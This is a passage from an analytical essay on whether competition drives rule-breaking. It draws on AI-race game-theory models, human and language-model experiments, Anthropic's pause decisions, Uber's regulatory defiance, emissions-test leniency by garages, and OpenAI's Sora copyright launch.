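UNSAFE is better whatever the rival does. If the chance of being found out is instead 50 per cent, an UNSAFE team earns only 1.2 against a SAFE rival and 1.5 against an UNSAFE one. A SAFE team facing an UNSAFE rival earns 1.8, because it takes the whole market whenever the rival is caught. If the teams cared only about this round, exactly one would play UNSAFE, as in the middle range of the launch game.

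The prize changes the result. Suppose that $W = 100$, $B = 10{,}000$ and $q = 0.6$, and that no one is found out. The average earnings per round, allowing for setbacks, are then:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always UNSAFE** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a 50 per cent chance of being caught barely changes it. The payoff of 61 falls to 60.5, and the payoff of 31 falls to 30.6. A team caught breaking the rules loses a round's revenue, worth about 2, but keeps its lead in the race for a prize of 10,000. Han and colleagues found the same in short races, even when a caught team lost its market revenue for many later rounds. If real markets resemble this one, penalties proportional to current sales will not deter a developer that expects to win the whole market.

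Han and colleagues assumed that teams tend to imitate whoever is earning more. In a large population, UNSAFE play is then more likely to take over than SAFE play if it earns more on average against an even mix of the two. In a short race the market revenue is small enough to ignore. A SAFE team earns $B/2W$ per round against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE team earns $(1-q)vB/W$ against a SAFE rival and half that against an UNSAFE one. UNSAFE play therefore spreads when

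$$(1-q)\,\frac{3vB}{2W} > \frac{B}{2W}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

The teams would all earn more by playing SAFE together when $q > 1 - 1/v$. With $v = 1.5$, this threshold is a setback risk of about 33 per cent, and careful play spreads without regulation above about 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, the teams race even though they would all earn more if none did. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one UNSAFE team, which then wins.

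Between 67 and 78 per cent, a team does better to play SAFE if it knows its rival will too. Everyone playing SAFE is therefore also an equilibrium, but imitation leads teams away from it because a lone SAFE team earns almost nothing. In this range, a credible promise to play SAFE could be enough to prevent the race.

How often teams play UNSAFE also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the race on networks where a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. UNSAFE play became much less common on these networks, but it hardly changed on a regular grid where every team had the same number of rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms.

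### When a penalty reduces welfare

If the setback risk is below 33 per cent, penalising UNSAFE play makes the teams poorer. At a risk of 10 per cent, two UNSAFE teams earn about 69 each per round, compared with 51 for two SAFE teams. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave such races alone.

But they measured welfare by the racers' own average earnings, and even when they let a setback spread, it reached only other teams in the race. If each UNSAFE team also did more than about 18 units of harm per round to outsiders, stopping it would raise total welfare. The result is therefore a reason not to require precautions that protect only the developer, but it doesn't support leniency when a chatbot digitally undresses strangers.

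In long races the prize is far off and the revenue from each round matters more, so the chance of being found out does affect behaviour. The teams may even be more careful than is profitable. With no chance of being found out, a team that starts SAFE and then copies its rival has the advantage over UNSAFE teams once the setback risk passes 25 per cent, but the teams would earn more by all playing UNSAFE until that risk reaches 50 per cent.

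Copying is much less effective in short races. By the time the careful team retaliates in the second round, the other team is half a step ahead, and if both then move at the same speed, the careful team never catches up. This argument assumes the winner takes the entire prize. If head starts fade as quickly as Lieberman and Montgomery's review suggests, a half-step lead should matter less and retaliation should deter more.

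Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, therefore gave careful teams other ways to respond. A punishing team plays SAFE and slows down any rival that has just played UNSAFE, but slows itself somewhat too. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. A rewarding team speeds up SAFE rivals, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge, but also slows itself down.

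Punishment reduced UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone even when it slowed the punisher as much as the offender. If it was strong enough to bring both to a halt, SAFE play had the advantage throughout the zone. Rewards helped only when the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. Teams that gave rewards remained rare, because a SAFE team that accepted rewards without giving any always did better. Even so, rewarding teams helped SAFE play recover after UNSAFE play had taken over. Where the setback risk was low, strong punishment suppressed racing that would have made the teams richer, but rewards did not. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high.

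The sanctions that worked in this study reduced speed, while the chance of being found out in the earlier study reduced only revenue. This suggests that an order delaying a product could deter a racing developer when a fine with the same cost on paper would not, but no one tested that comparison directly.

### A weak rule for the wrong firm

In these races each team builds its whole product. Many AI products instead pass through two firms, one that trains a general model and one that adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a minimum safety standard for only the second firm can make the product less safe.

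Suppose a model developer and an app maker both add safety to a product. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms share equally, and each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each firm earns $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. If a regulator requires the app maker to bring the product's safety to at least 0.8, the developer can add nothing, knowing that the app maker must do all the work or leave the market. The developer then earns 0.8 instead of 0.75, the app maker's earnings fall to $0.8 - 0.64 = 0.16$, and safety drops from 1 to 0.8.

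A stronger rule for both firms can leave everyone better off. If the developer must add at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.3, the developer earns 0.94 and the app maker 0.81. Each firm benefits because the other is required to comply, which a promise alone could not have guaranteed.

Laufer and colleagues assumed that firms obey the standard, so the safety loss they found comes from lawful cost-cutting rather than violations. The result also applies less directly to a developer that releases its own app, as OpenAI did with Sora 2. It is most relevant to laws that regulate particular uses of AI but not the underlying models.

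### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the repeated race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played as a company against one anonymous opponent, with the single-round payoffs in the first table above. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2.

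Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose UNSAFE 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group.

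The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. That group chose UNSAFE 64.0 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after they controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and people from South Africa made up about 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

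The rules may explain why it mattered so little whether the maximum risk of a setback was 60 or 90 per cent. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays SAFE, one UNSAFE move is enough to win outright. With a maximum of 90 per cent, that move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 tokens, compared with 59 for playing SAFE throughout and sharing the prize. With a maximum of 60 per cent, the risk is just under 7 per cent, so a brief violation carried little risk in either group despite the high maximum.

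The finding in the title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. In their fullest regression, among players who had just played SAFE and were at an average position in the race, the odds of an UNSAFE move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played UNSAFE. In their preregistered regression, the link with the opponent's last move was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

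The evidence on how falling behind affects play is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose SAFE, those who were further behind chose UNSAFE more often, but this association was only just significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.113$). In a simpler regression without interactions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns do not establish what caused a player's next move. It is safer to conclude that people tend to respond to UNSAFE play with more UNSAFE play.

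### How language models played it

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) had language models play the same race. It first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, could follow the game.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall the rules | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
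| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

This model could state the rules and still be wrong about who was ahead. If it played UNSAFE after falling behind, a reader might mistake a miscount for a response to competition. The researchers did not run this test on the seven newer models whose play they compared with people's, and those models may well track the game better.

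The newer models differed greatly from one another. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average of 56 per cent, but its individual games differed from people's. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered about 87 per cent of the games. People produced all eleven patterns, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two, and 52 per cent of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none.

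Claude Opus 5's response to risk was closer to theory than people's was. The evolutionary model of this game, at its main setting, predicts about 99 per cent UNSAFE play when the maximum setback risk is 10 per cent and about 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. Opus 5 almost always chose UNSAFE at the low risk and almost never at the high risk. People's choices hardly varied with the risk level, as in the original experiment.

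The instructions often affected the models' choices more than the game itself did. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly averse to it, raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters and changing the story around the game changed the rate of UNSAFE play by as much as 34 points. A simulated firm's recklessness may therefore result largely from how the experimenter worded the prompt.

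Neither study can show that AI companies break rules because their rivals do. The players broke no law or promise and faced no regulator. Their choices harmed no one outside the game, but a firm's interests are most likely to diverge from the public's when outsiders bear the harm. The players also had only two minutes and a prize of £2, whereas a company has lawyers, investors and months to deliberate. The human experiment makes it more plausible that one violation prompts another, but we can't draw conclusions about firms from the size of the effect.

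### Anthropic's two decisions

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, for fear that the least careful developers would set the pace. That pledge resembled the strategy of always playing SAFE in these models. Anthropic's newer commitments that depend on what rivals do are closer to the conditional strategy, in which a team matches its rival's behavior.

On 30 November 2026, however, Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on its rivals. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The stated purpose was to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier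 models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. If the estimate is right, the delay itself does little for safety, although the company could still use the six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic also probably loses much less ground in the race than six weeks would suggest.

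The pledge that Anthropic abandoned could have required a pause of unknown length at a time it did not choose, while the November delay was short and Anthropic chose its timing. This difference helps reconcile the two decisions, because a firm that would refuse a SAFE move with a large setback can still make one that slows it only slightly. The conditional strategy begins with a SAFE move, made before the team knows what its rival will do. The delay could serve as that opening move if other developers respond with delays of their own.

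The pause in releases may be the more revealing decision, because Anthropic could lose customers as well as research time. A developer that believed falling behind at all would lose it the race should not have volunteered to pause. Anthropic seems to have judged that it could hold back alone, at least for a limited period, and remain competitive. That counts against the claim that rivals leave a developer no choice.

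## Uber and vehicle emissions testing: rule-breaking under competition before AI

The players in the race experiments had no regulators or customers. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had both, and it defied taxi laws in several cities for years, partly by growing so popular that officials hesitated to act. One company's history can't show whether competition itself makes firms break rules, but a study of New York State garages that test vehicle emissions comes closer.

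### How Uber entered cities

Uber initially followed the rules, as Kang recounts in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*. It started as UberCab, which let registered limousine drivers take bookings through an iPhone app in their idle hours. Two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, paid ordinary people to carry passengers in their own cars. Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute them, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". In 2012 Uber launched UberX, which used the same model as its rivals, and Kalanick began to argue that the taxi rules didn't cover it.

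This reversal is unusually good evidence on two of the requirements for a rule-breaking equilibrium. Kalanick's remark suggests that Uber knew a breach was likely, although he was lobbying at the time and may have overstated his legal opinion. Uber also asked governments to enforce the rule against its rivals before breaking it itself, as a firm would if it were losing customers by complying alone.

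Uber's usual method was to open without permission and grow fast. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) cites reports that Uber ignored a cease-and-desist demand from transit regulators in San Francisco, its first city. It cut fares so far that in some places it paid part of the passenger's fare. According to Kang, Uber told drivers to ignore official warnings, agreed to pay their fines, and used a system called Grayball to identify government officials and hide its cars from them in the app. Between 2013 and 2014 it expanded from 60 cities to 250. Hiding from inspectors makes it hard for a company to claim that it broke the rules by mistake, though it may still believe that the law is on its side.

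Miami-Dade County in Florida had some of the strictest rules for hired cars. Passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a minimum fare more than three times the hourly taxi rate. Uber opened anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers. Hughes reports in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that Uber and Lyft together paid about $4 million in fines there. Even if Uber had paid the full amount, the fines would come to less than $400 per driver.

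In January 2016 the chairman of the county commission sponsored a bill that Uber said would make it impossible to stay. Uber emailed its customers, urging them to write to their commissioners. Within days the chairman withdrew the bill, and a pro-Uber ordinance won a preliminary vote by 10 to 2. The county legalised the service that May.

Uber used its riders as a lobby elsewhere too. When Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed a cap on Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a button to its app that purported to show how long users would wait under his plan, and the wait shown was always 25 minutes. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. In Virginia, after the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved and hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's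 transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. Several weeks later, the state issued a temporary permit.

Firms that follow the rules can lose heavily when their rivals don't, as New York's taxi owners did. Kang reports that a medallion, the permit that a taxi had to carry, cost over $1 million at its peak in 2013 and under $200,000 three years later. This drop doesn't measure the loss to society, since medallions had been so expensive partly because the city limited their number, which benefited owners at the expense of passengers.

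### A business plan that depends on changing the law

Barry and Pollman coined the term *regulatory entrepreneurship* for building a business whose success depends largely on getting the law changed. They distinguish it from *regulatory arbitrage*, in which a firm gets better treatment under the existing rules by changing the form of a transaction but not its substance. UberCab was closer to arbitrage, since it took the rules as given and relied on limousine drivers who were already registered. UberX needed cities to change their taxi laws or stop enforcing them, and a credible promise not to enforce a law is as good as repeal for a regulatory entrepreneur.

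A regulatory entrepreneur can try to change the law without breaking it first. Google, for example, invested in self-driving cars knowing that it would need states to allow them on their roads. But launching illegally has an advantage over lobbying, because the company gains users who will miss the product if the government takes it away.

The tactic works best for a company that can add users quickly and cheaply, as a software firm can but an advertising agency can't. The company also needs an easy way to contact its users, and it helps to know where they live, so that their complaints go to their own representatives. Barry and Pollman add that the users should include rich people, because American policy is most likely to change when high earners want it to. They say the users should also include people with sympathetic stories. Uber's advertisements in New York featured drivers who had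 struggled to find work or pay their mortgages.

A company can treat a small fine as a running cost, but its executives will be more careful if they might go to prison. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and Barry and Pollman report that mobile-payment companies have been less willing to test the limits of those laws. They also expect the tactic to work better against local and state laws, which governments can change more quickly than national ones.

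It also matters who enforces the law. Kang points out that popularity protects a company only from elected governments. A competitor or an injured person who can sue has no reason to care how many users the defendant has. Napster, the music-sharing service, was popular but went bankrupt after a court issued an injunction against it. AI developers accused of infringing copyright also face private plaintiffs.

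In the launch game, the expected sanction S did not depend on how fast the violator grew. Suppose instead that S is 45, which is enough to make both developers comply, but that a lone violator has a 40 per cent chance of getting the law changed before it pays anything. Its expected sanction drops to 27, and it earns 113 by violating instead of 100 by complying. If two violators lobby together, their chance of changing the law might be 60 per cent, which lowers each one's expected sanction to 18. A developer whose rival has already broken the rule then earns 77 by violating and 70 by complying. Violating is now the dominant choice, even though the fine set by law has not changed. On these made-up numbers, one firm's violation lowers the expected sanction for the next, which may be part of the reason Uber followed Lyft.

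### Where the tactic failed

In the Netherlands, Uber failed to legalise UberPop, a service that used drivers without taxi licences. Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019), in *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*, attribute this to the difficulty of turning users' support into legal change in a heavily institutionalised system, where Uber's strategies did not fit together. In a passage that Hughes quotes, they report that the ministry refused to treat Uber as a legitimate partner in writing new rules while UberPop was violating the taxi law. The violation therefore kept Uber out of the negotiations, although it was expected to give the company leverage, and Uber eventually shut the service down. The case also fits Barry and Pollman's expectation about national laws, though one failure can't show which explanation is right.

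Uber and Lyft also lost in Austin, Texas, where three-quarters of residents commuted by car and relatively few relied on the apps. Voters backed the city's ride-hailing rules by 56 per cent to 44 in 2016, and both companies withdrew. A few smaller companies that were willing to follow the rules took over, and surveys found that most residents had little trouble without Uber and Lyft. A ride-hailing company could therefore operate under Austin's rules, but it is less clear that one could have done so while competing with Uber and Lyft, because the smaller companies took over only after the two had left.

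The scooter-rental companies Bird and Lime copied Uber's approach and grew at least as fast, reaching 125 cities and more than 10 million rides within about a year. But their scooters blocked pavements, and no large group of drivers depended on them for income, so cities impounded them without much public backlash. Airbnb, which brokers short-term home rentals, had more success at first and won concessions in several cities. It then lost support as residents blamed it for rising rents, and New York City eventually enforced its limits on short-term rentals strictly.

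### Is it wrong to break a law in order to change it?

Hughes argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is presumptively unethical in a democracy. A company expects others not to steal its equipment or money, and many of the rights it relies on exist only because the law defines them. Business regulations also define rights, because they determine how competitors may use their property. A hotel owner, for instance, has a legal right not to face competition from unlawful accommodation. On this view, a company that flouts regulations while relying on its own legal rights resembles a thief who expects the police to guard his house.

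Hughes doesn't think that companies must obey every law. They may break one that is transparently unjust, such as a segregation law. The duty to obey holds when three conditions are met:

- The business relies on property rights that are large or complex.
- Well-informed people can reasonably believe that the law is just.
- The business can seek a change through a political process that will give its arguments a hearing.

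Hughes insists that a business use the political process, even a flawed one, as long as the business has access to it, because disobedience can defeat a law that most people support. If a tenth of a city's residents ignore its limits on short-term rentals and inspectors can't find the apartments, persuading the other nine-tenths doesn't help the law's defenders.

Philadelphia is the hardest case for this view. Uber began operating there in 2014, and Hughes accepts that it may have been entitled to start while it was unclear whether the taxi rules applied. In 2015 a court ruled that they did, but Uber kept operating. The agency that regulated taxis had a reputation for patronage, and taxi-medallion owners may have had too much influence over it. Hughes replies that Uber could have gone to the state legislature, and takes the legislature's 2016 change to the law as evidence that it would have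 listened earlier.

That inference is weak, because by 2016 Uber had spent two years acquiring riders in Philadelphia, and the legislature may have listened because of them. Uber's lobbying is better evidence for Hughes's argument. By 2014 the company was already putting substantial resources into lobbying and had hired David Plouffe, who had worked for Barack Obama. With that kind of help, Uber could get a hearing, even if it couldn't be sure of winning.

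Kang defends some of this lawbreaking as a kind of referendum. Medallion systems dated from the 1930s and had come to protect taxi companies from competition, but few voters had thought about them. Voters also could not judge ride-hailing until they had tried it, and regulators might have banned it before then. By launching first, Uber let the public try the service and forced officials to decide publicly. Kang does not claim that the companies deserve to win. A launch can also show the government that the public dislikes a product, as many people disliked the scooters.

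Austin fits this argument poorly. Uber and Lyft lost an actual referendum there, then got the rules they wanted from the state legislature, which overrode the city, as Kang concedes in a footnote. Uber also controls much of what voters see. It can subsidise fares until the law it wants is secure, or add a button in its app that always predicts a 25-minute wait.

Another difficulty is that the benefits of a new service tend to appear before its harms. A passenger notices a cheap ride at once, but rents and traffic take years to change. Hughes cites a study that found that ride-hailing companies were the biggest contributor to growing congestion in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016. Temporary permits like Virginia's would let the public try a service lawfully while officials watched for such effects. Kang could fairly answer that Virginia granted its permit only after Uber had defied an order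 to stop.

Kang's case is strongest when a rule protects established firms at their customers' expense, since customers can then judge whether they are better off without it. It is much weaker when customers like the violation but it harms other people, as a lenient emissions test clearly does. Hughes's objection is then harder to answer, because officials cannot tell from a product's popularity whether the harm is worth it.

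### Garages that pass dirty cars

Many American states require emissions tests for cars and leave the testing to private garages. The garage is supposed to fail a polluting car, but the owner wants a pass, and the garage wants the owner's future repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 in the New York metropolitan area and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete by charging less.

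Garages could compete by being lenient. When a garage failed a car, the owner was 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. That customer might be worth a good deal. By one estimate, service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, about half of which would typically be gross profit.

Bennett and colleagues counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each garage, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They then compared pass rates, controlling for the car's mileage, make, model and age, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Because only about 7 per cent of cars failed, this means each extra competitor turned roughly one failure in every hundred into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to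 the sixth.

The researchers never saw a mechanic cheat, so they had to rule out innocent explanations. One check used 442 garages that tested only the fleets of organisations such as universities and electric utilities, and so had no customers to lose. In the published estimates, these garages' pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each neighbouring garage, rather than rising. Competition can't explain a fall, so the fleet garages may differ from the others in some other way, which makes them a less reliable comparison.

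A difference in the testing rules for older and newer cars provides better evidence. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets the car's checks on its own emissions system, and the owner then has to drive for some time before the checks are complete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two checks incomplete, but cars from 2001 onwards were allowed only one, which made it harder to pass by erasing the codes.

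Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on newer cars. Older cars fail more often, which could account for part of the difference. But if areas with more competitors simply had better mechanics or cleaner cars, the pass rate of newer cars should have risen at least a little too. The result also suggests that a regulator can reduce the pressure to cheat by making the rule harder to evade, without changing the penalty.

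New garages had the most to gain from leniency. About 40 per cent of them stopped testing within a year, and they couldn't attract customers with introductory prices. Each nearby competitor raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. With no competitors nearby, however, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established garage's. On these estimates, new garages were the more lenient group only when they had five or more competitors nearby, far more than most garages had. This qualifies Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that entrants lead the race to the bottom.

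In 2010, New York State audited every testing facility at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Losing a licence is a severe penalty for a garage, but fewer than 2 in every 100 facilities had theirs revoked or suspended. Earlier studies, mostly of an older testing method, had estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. If fraud was anywhere near that common in New York, a garage that cheated occasionally had little reason to expect punishment.

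### When competition corrupts and when it disciplines

The garages cheated to please customers, but competition could also encourage rule-breaking by reducing profits. In the model in *Competitive vices* (Branco and Villas-Boas, 2015), following the rules raises a firm's cost per unit but lowers its chance of being caught in a violation. A firm that is caught loses its profits. Greater competition leaves firms with less profit to lose, so they invest less in following the rules.

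Thin profit margins can produce this result because a firm that earns little has little to lose. Suppose compliance costs $1 per unit and reduces the chance of losing the profit from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. A firm with a margin of $10 expects $8.10 per unit if it complies (90 per cent of $9) and $7 if it doesn't. If competition cuts the margin to $4, the firm expects $2.70 by complying and $2.80 by cheating. It stops complying, although neither the rule nor the chance of detection has changed. Shavell made a similar point about firms with few assets, but a firm with plenty of assets may also cheat if the line of business it could lose isn't worth much.

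Branco and Villas-Boas conclude that less than perfect competition is best for society, and that regulators should monitor more closely as competition increases. They do not conclude that monopoly is good. Weaker competition still harms customers through higher prices and worse service, and a regulator may be able to preserve the benefits of competition by paying for more inspections.

However, a study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that competition effectively deters corporate misconduct. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their product markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct,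 for example if firms respond to new competitors by serving niches or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional reaction.

Customers' reactions to the violation help reconcile these findings. A car owner who gets an undeserved pass on an emissions test is pleased and comes back, while an investor who discovers that an adviser has sold them a bad product leaves if there is another adviser to go to. Competition makes it easier for both customers to act, so it rewards undeserved passes and punishes the sale of bad products. Studies that combine many kinds of misconduct will get different results depending on which kind is more common in the sample.

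### When the market punishes a violator

Share prices give a rough measure of how much the market punishes a firm beyond the legal penalty. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke American environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value. But the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so damaged reputations explained little of them. The researchers concluded that it is mainly the law, not the market, that disciplines polluters.

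This agrees with the British study by Armour and colleagues, in which financial firms lost reputation for wronging customers or investors but not for wronging third parties, although the two studies covered different countries and offences. Since the reputational loss in Britain was almost nine times the fine, a £10 million fine would cost a firm about £100 million in total if it had cheated customers, but only about £10 million if it had harmed third parties. To deter both offences equally, a regulator would have to make the fine for harming third parties about ten times larger.

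This is probably because a firm's reputation is what other people expect when they deal with it. When a bank misleads some of its customers, the rest have reason to think they may be next, so they leave or demand better terms, and lenders may do the same. When a factory pollutes a river, its product is as good as before, and may even be cheaper because the factory saved money on filters. The people downstream are angry, but they can't stop buying from the factory unless they are already customers.

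Emissions testing is a more extreme case because garages lost business when they correctly failed a dirty car, while the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in where the owner took the car the next year. Neither share-price study could have detected this effect, since both examined only firms that regulators had already caught. Both studies were also limited to publicly traded companies, so their results may not apply to a start-up whose value depends on a few private investors.

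Outsiders can still hurt a firm through someone it depends on, by persuading customers to leave, suing, or winning over voters. Uber faced much more aggressive regulation once problems with safety and discrimination on its service became public, but many of the people affected were its own passengers rather than outsiders. If these older findings hold for AI, outsiders' protests will change a developer's behaviour mainly when they reach a court, a regulator, or a business partner such as an advertiser or an app store.

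## OpenAI's Sora 2 and copyrighted characters

OpenAI launched a video app that could generate other companies' characters without permission, and then had to win over the characters' owners. Uber had also grown first, but it used its riders to win over officials. In *Sora update #1*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the aim was to make the app so compelling that many owners would want to take part.

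### From launch to closure

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound from a written prompt, along with a social app called Sora. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025), which cited the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had begun telling talent agencies and studios about the app only the week before. Copyrighted material could appear unless its owner asked OpenAI to exclude it. Owners couldn't exclude everything at once and had to submit separate requests to block specific characters or flag particular videos, according to Barkin's *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*.

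OpenAI treated its users' faces differently from copyrighted characters. In its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company promised users that only they would decide who could use their likeness. The announcement didn't mention copyrighted characters.

Users were soon making clips of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and of Pikachu on a grill. The app was open only to iPhone users with an invitation, but it reached the top of Apple's App Store in four days and passed a million downloads in five, according to Broderick and Bumas in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*. On 3 October, at about the time the app reached the top, Altman announced that copyright owners would get controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who let users generate their characters. By 8 October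 the app was refusing so many prompts that users were complaining, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. It even refused prompts for Dracula and Steamboat Willie, who are in the public domain.

OpenAI reversed itself a second time over dead celebrities, whom the consent rule didn't protect. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October after his daughter complained. OpenAI then let estates ask for a likeness to be excluded, which was another opt-out. Rosenberg argues that most of the damage had been done by then.

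On 11 December, Disney announced that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years and invest $1 billion in the company. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the app went offline on 26 April. The Disney deal collapsed too, and no money had changed hands, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

### Why an opt-out reverses the usual rule

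Anyone who wants to use a copyrighted character normally needs explicit permission, as the lawyer Jason Bloom points out in Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI's Copyright Gamble* (2025). Under this opt-in system, an owner who says nothing is treated as having refused, whereas an opt-out system treats silence as consent. The difference matters most to owners who have never heard of the app. OpenAI had notified large studios and agencies, but Barkin warns that smaller creators may not have been told.

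If a clip infringed a copyright, it did so whether or not the owner had used OpenAI's form to object in advance. The company's best defence was *fair use*, the American doctrine that allows some uses without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the original's market.

Barkin applies fair use separately to copying works to train the model and to the clips it produces. For the clips, most of the factors seem to weigh against OpenAI. Cartoon characters are creative works, which get more protection than factual ones. A clip may copy the most recognisable part of a work, and people may watch it instead of the original. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court also held that the first factor will probably weigh against a commercial use with much the same purpose as the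 original, unless the copier has some other justification. Putting SpongeBob in a new plot may therefore not qualify as fair use, although a parody would have a better chance.

The law was unsettled, then, but it leaned against OpenAI. The custom of asking first was much clearer.

### Provocation, accepted risk or mistake

OpenAI must have expected Sora to generate copyrighted characters, since it had told the studios that this would happen. Altman wrote that the company had spent a lot of time discussing the issue before launch. It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted the outcry, or whether it thought the clips were illegal.

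The law professor Ed Lee thought OpenAI had planned the outcry. In Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out* (2025), he called the reversal predictable and accused OpenAI of "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to get as much media coverage as possible. Earlier OpenAI launches had followed a similar pattern. In 2024 the company released a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson, and withdrew it when she objected. In March 2025 its image generator produced a flood of pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. But this pattern would also fit a company that merely tolerated a lot of risk. The Ghibli episode was also legally safer, because copyright protects characters but not an animation style.

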